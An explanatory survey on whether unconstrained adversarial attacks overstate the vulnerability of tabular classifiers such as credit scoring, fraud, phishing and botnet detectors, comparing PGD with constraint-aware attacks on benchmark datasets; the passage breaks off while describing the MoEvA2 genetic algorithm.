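# Do Unconstrained Attacks Overstate the Vulnerability of Tabular Classifiers?

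## Tabular classifiers, adversarial examples and the rules that records obey

A tabular classifier is a machine learning model that assigns a class to a record made of named columns, such as a loan application, a card payment or a minute of network traffic. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. Research on adversarial examples began mostly with images, and the best-known methods for making them come from that work. These methods also run on tables, because a table row, like an image, is a list of numbers. But most of the records they produce break rules that every genuine record obeys. For example, the monthly instalment does not match the loan, or a card is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what it means for the safety of the models.

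### What the classifiers decide, and what an attacker wants

A credit scoring model uses the amount and term of a loan and the applicant's income and credit history to predict whether the borrower will repay it. Fraud detection models classify payments. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that global losses to card fraud were 33.41 billion US dollars in 2024 and that reviewing every transaction by hand is impractical, so machine learning models do most of the screening.

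A phishing detector judges web addresses and the pages behind them. Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020), in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*, used 87 columns for their detector. Some come from the text of the address (its length and the number of dots, hyphens and other special characters), some from the content of the page, and some from outside services that report on the domain. The columns from outside services were the most informative. Botnet detection looks for hijacked computers that an operator controls remotely. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, trained a neural network to identify infected machines on a university campus from statistics about the bytes, packets and connections that each machine sends.

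In all of these settings, one class has a bad outcome for the person behind the record: a refused loan, a blocked payment, a flagged page or a quarantined machine. An evasion attack tries to move a record out of that class by changing the record, not the model. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraudulent payment that passes as legitimate once its amount changes from 100 to 101 euros.

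The change has to be small, because a loan approved on a different, better application doesn't reveal a weakness in the classifier. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make, measured by a chosen distance.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is one of the strongest attacks on image classifiers, and much of the work on tables starts from it. It repeats one step:

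$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct class and $h$ is the model's score. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model gets further from the right answer. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for each entry of the input, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every entry with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. If the result is further from the original input than the budget $\epsilon$ allows, $\Pi$ moves it back within the budget. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it is used here to increase the loss, in search of the input on which the model does worst.

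The attacker needs the model's gradients for this, so they must either know its parameters (a "white-box" attack) or train a substitute model and hope that examples that fool it also fool the original. Neural networks have gradients, but random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which Zeng and colleagues describe as a common choice for fraud detection in production, do not. Attacks on these tree models use search or repeated queries instead.

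The two common distances are $L_\infty$, the largest change in any single column, and $L_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Because columns can have different units, such as months and euros, researchers rescale them first, often so that each runs from 0 to 1. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, allowed an $L_2$ change of up to 0.2 on a set of loan records with 47 columns scaled this way. The largest possible distance between two such records is $\sqrt{47}$, or about 6.86.

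For images, a budget of this sort is nearly the only constraint an attack needs. Each pixel is a brightness value within a fixed range, often 0 to 255, and no rule ties it to its neighbours. If an attack changes a thousand pixels by two or three units each, the result is still a picture, and a person would almost always describe it in the same words as before. The image becomes invalid only if a value falls below 0 or rises above 255, and clipping the value to the limit fixes that. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) also contrasts images, for which "simple boundary clipping is sufficient", with tables, which mix continuous, integer and categorical columns, each with its own range.

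### Four kinds of rule

A domain constraint, or rule, is a condition that every genuine record in a field satisfies. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts these rules into four kinds, which are useful for understanding most of the literature.

Some columns are immutable, meaning that the attacker cannot change them, and the rest are mutable. A borrower can ask for a different amount or misstate an income, but cannot edit the file that a credit bureau keeps. This kind of rule is a little different from the other three because it concerns what the attacker can change. A record with an altered credit history may be perfectly possible, but this borrower could not have submitted it.

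Ranges set a lower and an upper limit on a column. For example, a payment must stay above zero and an age below 120. Pixel values have similar limits, and clipping enforces both kinds.

A column's type determines what values it can hold. The number of bank accounts, for example, must be an integer. A category such as card brand is usually given to the model in "one-hot" form, as a block of columns in which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. With three brands, the second brand is (0, 1, 0). A PGD step with $\alpha = 0.1$ may well turn that block into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), which doesn't represent any brand. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, list three ways a block can be invalid: it has a value other than 0 or 1, two or more active entries, or no active entries. A block with no active entries can occur legitimately when someone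 has left a column out of the inputs, but they count it as invalid because an attack cannot distinguish the two cases. To repair a record, they round the values in integer columns, set the highest entry of each block to 1 and set the rest to 0.

Tables differ most from images in the relations that tie their columns together. Some relations are inequalities. For example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, and an average lies between the minimum and the maximum. Other relations are conditional, and some are exact equalities. Chernikova and Oprea illustrate equalities with four columns that must add up to 1. The values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 form a feasible record. If the first rises to 0.5 and the last to 0.4, each value still looks ordinary by itself, but the sum is 1.36. An attack that ignores these relations is much more likely to violate an equality than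 an inequality. Almost any small change to a record breaks an equality, while a record that satisfies an inequality with room to spare can absorb a small change in any direction.

All four kinds can be written in one small formal language of comparisons and arithmetic joined by "and" and "or". The language can also refer to the record's original values, so it can express immutability (the new value equals the old one) and one-way rules (the number of connections may rise but not fall).

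Not every experiment enforces these constraints. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models pretrained to classify new tables from a few labelled rows, lets the attacker change any column retained in the data. It leaves mutability, type, range and cross-column rules to future evaluations.

### The attack objective with and without the rules

Write $H(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to record $x$, and $\delta$ for the change. Without rules, the attacker's problem is the one familiar from images:

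$$\text{find } \delta \text{ such that } H(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ and } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

With rules there is one more condition. If $\Omega$ stands for the whole set of rules and $\models$ for "satisfies", the problem becomes:

$$\text{find } \delta \text{ such that } H(x+\delta) \neq y,\ \ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon \text{ and } x+\delta \models \Omega$$

An altered record that meets the last condition is valid, or "feasible", as many authors call it. The original record is valid because it describes something that exists, so the search always starts from a valid point. The extra condition only removes candidates, so a perfect attacker cannot do better on the second problem than on the first.

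An unconstrained attack, such as plain PGD, works on the first problem, while a constraint-aware attack works on the second and uses the rules during its search. Filtering is a halfway procedure in which the researcher runs an unconstrained attack to the end and then discards any invalid results.

Filtering has a rough counterpart in practice. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, a public benchmark for such attacks, picture a deployed system that checks incoming records against the rules, quarantines any that fail and returns a rejection. An attacker who sends an impossible loan application to a system like that gains nothing from having fooled the classifier. (Whether someone could actually build the web page or send the traffic that a valid record describes is a further question, which the rules alone do not settle.)

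### One loan, worked through

The rule that authors quote most often from credit data is the repayment formula. For an amount $L$, a monthly interest rate $R$ and a term of $T$ months, the monthly instalment $I$ is

$$I = L \cdot \frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, $(1.01)^{36}$ is about 1.43077, so the instalment is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1.43077 / 0.43077$, or about 332.14.

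Suppose the model treats a high instalment as a sign of risk. An unconstrained attack follows the gradient and lowers the instalment to 300, leaving the other columns unchanged. The model now approves the loan, but no such loan exists, because 36 payments of 300 at 1% a month pay off only about 9,032. A borrower who had received 10,000 would still owe roughly 1,385 after the last payment.

A real loan with an instalment of 300 would need a different amount, term or rate. Changing only one of these would mean cutting the amount to about 9,032, extending the term to about 40.7 months, or lowering the rate to about 0.42% a month. The term can't be 40.7 months if it is a category with a short list of permitted values, as it is in the data that Zeng and colleagues use, and the lender normally sets the rate. The attacker therefore has to ask for less money. The model may or may not approve that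 application, since the record it approved combined an instalment of 300 with an amount of 10,000.

The perturbation budget does not separate the impossible loan from the possible one. Suppose for illustration that instalments in the data range from 0 to 1,500 and amounts from 0 to 40,000, and that both are rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The impossible loan is then closer to the original, at an $L_2$ distance of about 0.021, than the possible one, at about 0.032. Both are far inside a budget of 0.2.

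### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The counts below are for the versions that adversarial attack researchers use, which often differ from the raw files.

| Dataset | One record | Records | Columns | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | a Lending Club loan | 1,220,092 | 47 | 94 range limits, 19 immutable columns, 10 relations |
| CTU-13 | one machine's traffic during a time window | 198,128 | 756 | 324 immutable columns, 360 relations |
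| URL | a web address and its page | 11,430 | 63 | 14 relations |
| IEEE-CIS | an online card payment | 590,540 | 392 | one-hot categories, no negative amounts or counts |
| Sparkov | a simulated card payment | 1,296,675 | 11 | one-hot categories, ranges |

LCLD comes from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Attack papers usually describe the task as turning a rejected application into an accepted one, which is loose. Every loan in the data is one that Lending Club granted, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it or the lender wrote it off, as happened with about one loan in five. A predicted write-off stands in for a rejection. The 94 range limits are a minimum and a maximum for each of the 47 columns, taken from the training data, and the 19 immutable columns are those that Lending Club itself controls. Of the ten relations, seven are non-linear, the repayment formula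 among them. (The main table of *TabularBench* lists nine relations, its appendix ten.)

CTU-13 began as a recording of botnet traffic at the CTU University in the Czech Republic. Chernikova and Oprea condensed it into totals, minima and maxima for 17 common network ports. The attacker can alter the 432 columns that describe sent traffic, but not the other 324. The rules include a cap of 1,500 bytes on packet size and a ban on reducing the number of connections, since the malware needs the botnet's own traffic to do its job. Changing one total usually means changing several other columns on the same port. Botnet records are rare, but their exact share is unclear. Chernikova and Oprea count 3,869, about 2% of the total, while Simonetto and colleagues give 0.7% for a dataset of identical size.

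Hannousse and Yahiouche assembled the URL dataset, though later papers cut its columns from 87 to 63 and sometimes label it "ISCX-URL2016". Half of its addresses are phishing and half are legitimate. Seven of its relations are linear, such as the rule that a hostname cannot be longer than the address containing it. The other seven are conditional, such as the rule that an address containing "http" must also contain a slash.

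The two payment datasets have less extensive rules. IEEE-CIS contains real purchases made without a physical card, supplied by the payments company Vesta, and 3.5% of them are fraudulent. Grover, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *FDB*, a collection of fraud datasets, that data of this kind tends to be anonymised because the most useful columns, such as payment details and email addresses, are also the most confidential. Outsiders cannot specify relations between columns whose meaning is secret, so the rules for IEEE-CIS cover little beyond valid categories and non-negative numbers.

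Sparkov, by contrast, has readable columns (amount, merchant category, location and so on), but a program generated its payments. Grover and colleagues list its fraud rate as 5.7%, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The counts in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) for the same 1,296,675 payments give a rate of 0.58%.

Some of the comparisons use two more datasets. WiDS covers the survival of intensive-care patients and has about 30 linear relations. The other is a malware collection with 24,222 columns and only seven relations, most of which involve a very large number of columns.

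### Two success rates

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 loan records that the model had classified correctly, and the model misclassifies 600 of the altered records. Only 100 of the 1,000 altered records satisfy the rules, and the model misclassifies 30 of those 100.

The unchecked success rate is the share of attacked records that end up misclassified, whether valid or not, which here is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The image literature calls this the "attack success rate", and Dyrmishi and colleagues give the same general definition. The valid success rate is the share of attacked records for which the attack produces an example that is both misclassified and valid, which here is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The same altered record must meet both conditions. If an attack returns many candidates for each original, a valid candidate that fails to fool the model and an invalid one that fools it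 do not together count as a success.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues reported rule satisfaction, misclassification and the combination of the two in separate columns. *CaFA* (2025), which presents a constraint-aware attack, also separates compliance with the rules from what it calls the feasible success rate. Zeng and colleagues use a different denominator. Their "filtered success rate" is the share of *misclassified* records that are valid, which in the example is 30 out of 600, or 5%. This rate leaves out records that the attack failed to get misclassified, so it can be high even for an attack that rarely succeeds.

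Many papers instead report robust accuracy, the model's accuracy on attacked inputs, which depends even more on how the researcher treats invalid records. For the same model and attack in the example, robust accuracy is 40% if the researcher ignores the rules. It is 97% if every invalid record counts as a failed attack, and so as correctly classified, which is the convention in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and *TabularBench*. It is 70% if the researcher drops the invalid records and computes accuracy on the 100 that remain.

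## The view that unconstrained attacks exaggerate the danger

One explanation of the gap between the two success rates is that the higher rate counts successes that could never happen. For example, a lender who recomputes the instalment will refuse the impossible loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 300 before it reaches the classifier. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that such samples pose no risk because "any vigilant system could simply discard noncompliant samples". Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise note that ordinary data-quality checks, manual or automated, easily catch an invalid category or an out-of-range value.

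The argument is even stronger when the defender computes the columns. For example, a phishing detector itself measures the lengths of a web address and its hostname, and a hostname cannot be longer than the address that contains it. An attacker therefore cannot submit a record with a longer hostname, even if the detector does not filter out invalid records. Simonetto and colleagues warn that blindly applying image attacks to such data distorts the assessment of a model's robustness and hinders research on defences.

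The weaker form of this view is that an invalid example should not count as a successful attack, and counting invalid examples is enough to support it. Sheatsley and colleagues make the stronger claim that rules make a field harder to attack, so classifiers of network traffic or web pages are naturally more robust than classifiers of images. That claim also requires valid adversarial examples to be rare, which a count of invalid ones can't establish.

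Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2022, but researchers still use unconstrained attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers that includes phishing data, does not restrict its attacks to valid traffic and leaves that to future work.

### Why gradient steps break rules

Someone who falsifies a loan application by hand changes one or two entries, but a PGD step changes every column with a nonzero gradient, including those that barely matter to the model. Changing a column can break any relation that includes it. The botnet data has 432 mutable columns and 360 relations, so a single step can disturb a large share of the relations.

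Immutable columns are easy to protect because the researcher can leave them out of the gradient. Simonetto and colleagues describe PGD as changing only the mutable columns, so altered credit histories should not be the reason its examples are invalid.

Categories are harder because switching a card from one brand to another changes two entries by 1 each, an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), far over a budget of 0.2. Any change within the budget therefore leaves fractions in the brand entries, and rounding them restores the original brand. Whole numbers present a similar but smaller problem. If the number of accounts runs from 0 to 50, one account is 0.02 on the rescaled column, so a step of 0.005 adds a quarter of an account.

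Equality constraints are the easiest for an unconstrained attack to violate, because a small change to a genuine record in almost any direction breaks them. In the earlier example of four columns that must add up to 1, changing every column by the same amount preserves the sum only if two rise and two fall, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of increases and decreases.

Even favourable signs are not enough to satisfy the repayment formula. On the illustrative scales from the worked loan, a step that lowers both columns by 0.01 cuts the amount by 400, to 9,600, and the instalment by 15, to 317.14. But a loan of 9,600 at the same rate and term has an instalment of 318.86, so the record is off by about 1.7 after one step. Every further step in the same direction widens the gap.

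The gradient of the loss does not point back towards the surface. The model was also trained only on genuine records, which all lie on the surface, so its training data did little to constrain its scores elsewhere. This probably makes errors easy to find off the surface, although the experiments below do not isolate that effect.

### How rules add up

If an altered record satisfies each of $k$ rules independently with probability $p$, then

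$$P(\text{valid}) = p^k$$

The table applies this to the number of relations in three of the datasets.

| Chance of satisfying each rule | 10 rules (LCLD) | 14 rules (URL) | 360 rules (CTU-13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 69.8% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 86.9% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 22.9% | less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |

Real rules are not independent. Many of the botnet rules concern the same ports and share columns, so they tend to hold or fail together, and the true chance of validity may be well above the product. Some rules are also harder to satisfy than others. One equality that an attack almost never satisfies brings the product close to zero, whatever the other rules are. The kind of rule can therefore matter more than the number of rules, and LCLD, with ten relations that include the repayment formula, may be harder to satisfy than URL, with fourteen.

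### Misclassified records that could not exist

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test on a working financial system. BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, used a random forest of 500 trees to decide whether a payment could overdraw a customer's account. The forest had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. It took 46 columns as input, 16 of them mutable.

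The team ran three unconstrained attacks on the test requests that the forest had classified correctly. The Papernot attack works through a tree's decision nodes, altering the record to flip their outcomes until the tree's prediction changes. The team applied it to one tree after another until the whole forest's prediction changed. For the two gradient attacks, PGD and CW2, the team trained a substitute neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that network.

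Simonetto and colleagues later ran the same comparison on public data. They started from records in the class an attacker would want to escape: 4,000 randomly chosen loans, 389 botnet records, 1,308 malware files and 1,129 phishing addresses. The $L_2$ budget was 0.2, except for the botnet data, where it was 4.0 out of a possible 27.5. They attacked neural networks with PGD and random forests with the Papernot attack.

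| Records | Model | Attack | Unchecked success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank overdrafts | random forest | Papernot | 74.86% | 0% |
| Bank overdrafts | random forest | PGD, through a substitute network | 17.30% | 0% |
| Bank overdrafts | random forest | CW2, through a substitute network | 80.00% | 0% |
| LCLD | neural network | PGD | 22.20% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | neural network | PGD | 100% | 0% |
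| LCLD | random forest | Papernot | 11.86% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | random forest | Papernot | 13.02% | 0% |
| Malware | random forest | Papernot | 51.99% | 0% |
| URL | random forest | Papernot | 11.25% | 8.50% |

PGD fooled the botnet detector every time, but none of the 389 altered records described traffic that could exist. Ghamizi and colleagues call such examples false positives. Counting them as successful attacks makes the detector look useless.

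Keeping the changes small did not make the examples valid. In the bank's data, the PGD examples were on average only 0.10 from the original, yet all were invalid. The Papernot examples were 10.64 away on average. If all 46 columns run from 0 to 1, as the formal set-up assumes, two legitimate records can be at most $\sqrt{46}$, or about 6.8, apart, so many of these examples must have left the permitted ranges. Simonetto and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps and the perturbation budget, up to 0.4 for loans and 8 for botnet traffic, but PGD's valid success rate stayed at zero.

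The zero success rates have different causes. On the loan data, neither PGD nor the Papernot attack produced any valid record. On the botnet data, the Papernot attack produced a valid record for 79% of the originals and a misclassified one for 13%, but never one that was both. If validity and misclassification had been unrelated, the attack would have succeeded on about 10% of the originals. The changes that made the forest misclassify a record seem to have also made the record invalid.

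The phishing addresses are the exception. The attack produced a valid record for 84% of them, about what the formula above gives for 14 rules that each hold with probability 98.8%. The forest misclassified 127 of the 1,129 altered addresses, and 96 of those 127 were valid. The unchecked rate here overstates the valid rate by about a third, which is much less than the difference between 100% and zero. The rules for this dataset include inequalities and conditionals, which are easier to satisfy than equalities.

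### Repairing the records afterwards

One response is to let the attack finish and then repair its output. Simonetto and colleagues passed each PGD example to a mathematical solver, which looked for a nearby record that satisfied the rules and stayed within the budget. The solver succeeded for every botnet record and 2.43% of the loan records. The neural networks classified all the repaired records correctly, so the valid success rate was still zero.

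The loan example shows how a repair can undo an attack. With the rate and term held fixed, the nearest valid loan to the impossible one (10,000 with an instalment of 300) is, on the illustrative scales, about 9,575 with an instalment of about 318. The repair reverses more than half of the cut in the instalment that had led to approval. The solver minimises distance without using the classifier, so the repaired loan may no longer be approved.

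Ghamizi and colleagues tested a partly constrained version of the Papernot attack, which skipped immutable columns, checked ranges as it went and updated columns that depended on others. In a sample of 4,000 rejected overdraft requests, it caused misclassification for 25.85% and satisfied the rules for 0.20%, but never did both for the same request. They also ran a random search that aimed only to satisfy the rules. By their count, it tried 40,000 candidates for each request and found no valid records, which suggests that the rules allow very little of the search space.

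The same team did eventually break the bank's model. Their evolutionary search scored candidates on misclassification, distance, overdraft amount and rule satisfaction all at once. It found valid adversarial examples for 17.2% of the requests, and for 8.45% if the overdraft also had to exceed 1,000 currency units. The distance term turned out to be essential, because without it the search found no valid records at all. So the zeros in the table belong to attacks that ignored the rules, and the bank's model was not safe. (C-PGD and MoEvA2, the attacks that Simonetto and colleagues went on to propose, also use the rules during the search.)

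### Rules learned from traffic and web pages

The bolder claim, that rules themselves protect a classifier, rests mainly on experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues on two datasets, NSL-KDD and Phishing. NSL-KDD contains about 148,000 records of network connections, each benign or one of four kinds of attack, and derives from a collection made in 1999. Phishing, which is not the same as the URL dataset, contains 10,000 web pages, half of them fraudulent. The researchers cut NSL-KDD from 41 columns to 11 and Phishing from 48 to 10, mostly to make learning the rules feasible. Their neural networks were about 70% accurate on NSL-KDD and over 94% accurate on Phishing.

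They extracted the rules from the data instead of asking experts for them, using a method by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that some observed record breaks. Suppose a table has two yes/no columns, and every record is either (no, no) or (yes, yes). There are four possible rules of the form "the first column is this or the second column is that". The record (no, no) eliminates "the first is yes or the second is yes", and (yes, yes) eliminates "the first is no or the second is no". Together, the two remaining rules require the columns to match.

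For columns with continuous values, a clustering program first divides the values into ranges. Sheatsley and colleagues then chose the most permissive family of rules available, so that the attacker had as much freedom as possible. This left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for Phishing. Some of them match what network engineers already know, such as that a connection refused at the outset carries no data. (Rules learned from the training records alone also rejected 1.7% of genuine test records in NSL-KDD and 0.45% in Phishing, a small cost that a real filter would have to bear.)

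They then ran PGD in steps of 0.01. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the examples in each dataset broke a learned rule, and the highest share they report is 82%. Fractional categories do not explain these results, because categories could only change by whole units.

A repair step then used DPLL, a classic search procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to make invalid examples valid by changing up to a fifth of the columns. On Phishing, the repair failed for about 40% of the PGD examples, and enforcing the rules restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy. On NSL-KDD, accuracy also rose when PGD ran for many steps, because more of its examples then could not be repaired.

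Sheatsley and colleagues counted any example that still broke a rule after the repair as correctly classified. If about 40% of the examples fall into this group, this way of counting could by itself produce a gain of 34%. It is not the whole explanation, since the models also classified many of the successfully repaired examples correctly. But a failed repair is weak evidence that no valid adversarial example exists, because the procedure could change only about two columns and did not use the model.

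Their own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection, changes only the most influential column at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. DPLL could repair almost all of the Constrained Saliency Projection examples that broke a rule. This is good evidence that PGD breaks rules largely because it moves so many columns. It gives less support to the idea that the rules protect the model, since a modest change to the attack removed most of the violations.

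Sheatsley and colleagues nevertheless conclude more broadly that the part of the threat attackers can exploit in such fields is "likely narrower than previously understood". In preliminary experiments that enforced the rules at every step, they had found that the rules sometimes confined the attack to small regions around each record. They compare these regions to archipelagos and the space of unconstrained inputs to a supercontinent.

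### Where the rules cost the attacker little

Some early evidence does not support even a large correction. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) attacked a gradient-boosted tree model trained on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 columns. They applied Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO, three attacks that need only the model's outputs, to the 82 risky test applications that the model had correctly identified.

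At first all three attacks failed completely because they stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while this model rejected any application scoring above 0.192. With the right threshold, each attack succeeded on all 82 applications, but the altered records contained many impossible values, such as a number other than 0 or 1 in a yes/no column. Impossible values made up 47.6% of all values for Boundary, 87.0% for HopSkipJump and 1.6% for ZOO. Even ZOO's 1.6% comes to about one impossible value per application, if it refers to all 61 columns that the model read after one-hot encoding.

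Cartella and colleagues then corrected illegal values every time an attack altered a record. They rounded integers and one-hot blocks and set negative amounts to zero. This eliminated impossible values, but the success rate stayed at 100%, even after they also froze four columns that an applicant can't edit, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 and turned a rejection into an approval.

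Two features of the experiment made this easier. The rules covered types, signs and editability but not relations between columns, so the attacks did not have to satisfy anything like the repayment formula. The attacks also tried to keep changes small but had no fixed budget, so they could switch a category outright. Even so, the result shows that an attack that produces impossible values may not have needed them.

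The team also used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without human review. The paper omits the details of the system for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell what checks those six transactions passed. Cartella and colleagues report that their results on the IEEE-CIS card payments were similar to those on German Credit. On the same card payment data, an unconstrained attack by Zeng and colleagues in 2026 produced no valid misclassified payments.

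## The view that discarding invalid examples hides real weaknesses

A search that used the rules succeeded against the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model on 17.2% of requests. Someone who ran only the three unconstrained attacks and discarded the invalid examples would have reported a success rate of zero for the same model.

On this view, a near-zero success rate after filtering shows that one attack was unsuited to the task. Supporters agree that an impossible loan application is not a successful attack, but they don't think one attack's failure to find valid adversarial examples shows that such examples are absent, or even rare. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues argued that attacks that use the rules for valid data should be the minimum test for any new defence or tabular model.

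### What a success rate can prove

Suppose the model, the records to attack, the perturbation budget and the mutable columns are fixed. For each record $x$, let $B(x)$ be the set of altered records that the attacker can reach within the budget. Let $M$ be the set of records that the model misclassifies and $V$ the set of records that satisfy the rules.

A perfect unconstrained attacker succeeds on $x$ if some record lies in both $B(x)$ and $M$. A perfect constraint-aware attacker needs a record that also lies in $V$, so it never succeeds where the unconstrained attacker fails. If $U^*$ and $C^*$ are the shares of records on which the unconstrained and constraint-aware attackers succeed, then $C^* \le U^*$.

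Real attacks are not perfect. When one of them returns a valid, misclassified record within the budget, it proves that a perfect constraint-aware attacker would have succeeded there too. When it returns nothing, it proves nothing, because a better attack might have found something. The valid success rate from filtering, $F$, and the valid success rate of a constraint-aware attack, $A$, are therefore both lower bounds on $C^*$. For the same reason, the measured unchecked rate, $U$, is a lower bound on $U^*$:

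$$F \le C^{*}, \qquad A \le C^{*}, \qquad C^{*} \le U^{*}, \qquad U \le U^{*}$$

$U$ can be larger or smaller than $C^*$. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 loans have a misclassified record within the attacker's reach, and 500 have a valid one. An unconstrained attack that succeeds on 700 loans gives 70%, which overstates the true vulnerability of 50%. A weaker unconstrained attack that succeeds on 300 gives 30%, which understates it, even if all 300 records it finds are invalid.

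If a constraint-aware attack scores higher than the unchecked rate, the unchecked rate was too low. If it scores lower, the matter is undecided, because the constraint-aware attack may simply have missed valid examples. Showing that an unchecked rate is too high takes an upper bound on $C^*$, from an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof, and none of the attacks below supplies one. (The exception is an unchecked rate of 100%, which cannot be too low.)

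### Early attacks on network traffic

FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea built for botnet traffic, was one of the first attacks to use the rules while searching. At each step it picks the mutable column with the largest gradient, together with the "family" of columns that depend on it, such as the packet and byte counts on the same port. It changes the chosen column and then adjusts the rest of the family until the record is feasible again. Chernikova and Oprea found that as few as 12 additional network connections could make their detector classify an infected machine as harmless.

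In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a domain's rules make it harder to attack. They used two network-connection datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. In their rules, a few "primary" columns, mainly the transport protocol, limit the values that other columns can take. For example, a connection that does not use TCP cannot carry TCP flags. Their algorithm learns these limits from the data, treating a protocol and another column as compatible if they occur together in at least one training record.

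Their main attack changes the most influential column first, in whichever direction helps, and checks each change against the learned constraints. A second attack computes one general pattern of changes in advance and applies it to many records. With the constraints enforced, both attacks caused misclassification rates above 95%, about the same as on images. When the attacker could control only five randomly chosen columns, the success rate was still about 50%. They concluded that "constraints do not appear to make a domain robust".

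The 2020 result is nearly the opposite of what Sheatsley's 2021 paper concluded, partly from the same NSL-KDD data, but the two studies used quite different rules. The 2020 rules list which values may appear under which protocol and cannot express a relation such as a sum or a ratio. The 2021 study enforced 5,330 learned rules on NSL-KDD. The 2020 result is good evidence that simple compatibility rules don't protect a classifier, but it has little bearing on data like the loans, where the repayment formula sets an exact relation among four columns.

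### Turning rules into penalties

The FENCE code works only for botnet traffic. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues wanted attacks that would run on any table once the user had written down its rules. They converted each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies the rule and grows the further the record is from satisfying it.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ |
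| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b \rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of several permitted values | distance to the nearest permitted value |
| two rules joined by "and" | sum of the two penalties |
| two rules joined by "or" | smaller of the two penalties |

Suppose a lender offers terms of 36 or 60 months, and an altered application has a term of 40.7 months and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10. The term is 4.7 months from the nearest allowed value and there are 2 too many open accounts, so the penalty is 6.7. The impossible loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 300 has a penalty of 32.14, the difference between its instalment and the correct one.

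Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (C-PGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss that ordinary PGD increases. It looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that maximises

$$\ell(h(x+\delta), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega_i)$$

Each step is therefore meant to both fool the model and reduce the violations. Following a slope works best on convex (bowl-shaped) penalties, which have no false low points. The penalty for the loan term isn't convex, since it has low points at 36 and 60 months. C-PGD leaves such rules out of the gradient and instead repairs the record after each step.

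On the neural network for loans, C-PGD produced a valid record for 61.68% of the originals, a misclassified record for 22.03%, and a record that was both for 9.85%. Plain PGD had a misclassification rate of 22.20% on these loans, so the penalties barely reduced misclassification. On the botnet data, they reduced it from 100% to 17.57%, and C-PGD still produced no valid record.

Simonetto and colleagues blame the number of rules. Each of the 360 relations adds a term to the gradient, and many of these terms point in different or opposite directions. Doubling the number of attack steps from 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference, raising the valid success rate on loans to 10.75% and leaving it at zero on botnet traffic. FENCE had followed gradients successfully on traffic from the same source, changing one family of columns at a time. But it attacked a different network, so the two results are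 not a controlled comparison.

### A search with three objectives

The team's other attack, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm and does not use gradients. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters them at random, and retains the better ones. It tries to minimise the model's score for the class the attacker wants to escape, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty.

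The population begins as identical copies of the original record. The team also tried starting from random records, but the copies worked better, probably because the original already satisfies every rule. In each round, or generation, the algorithm creates new candidates by taking a run of columns from one parent and the rest from another. It then randomly changes some mutable columns within their permitted ranges.

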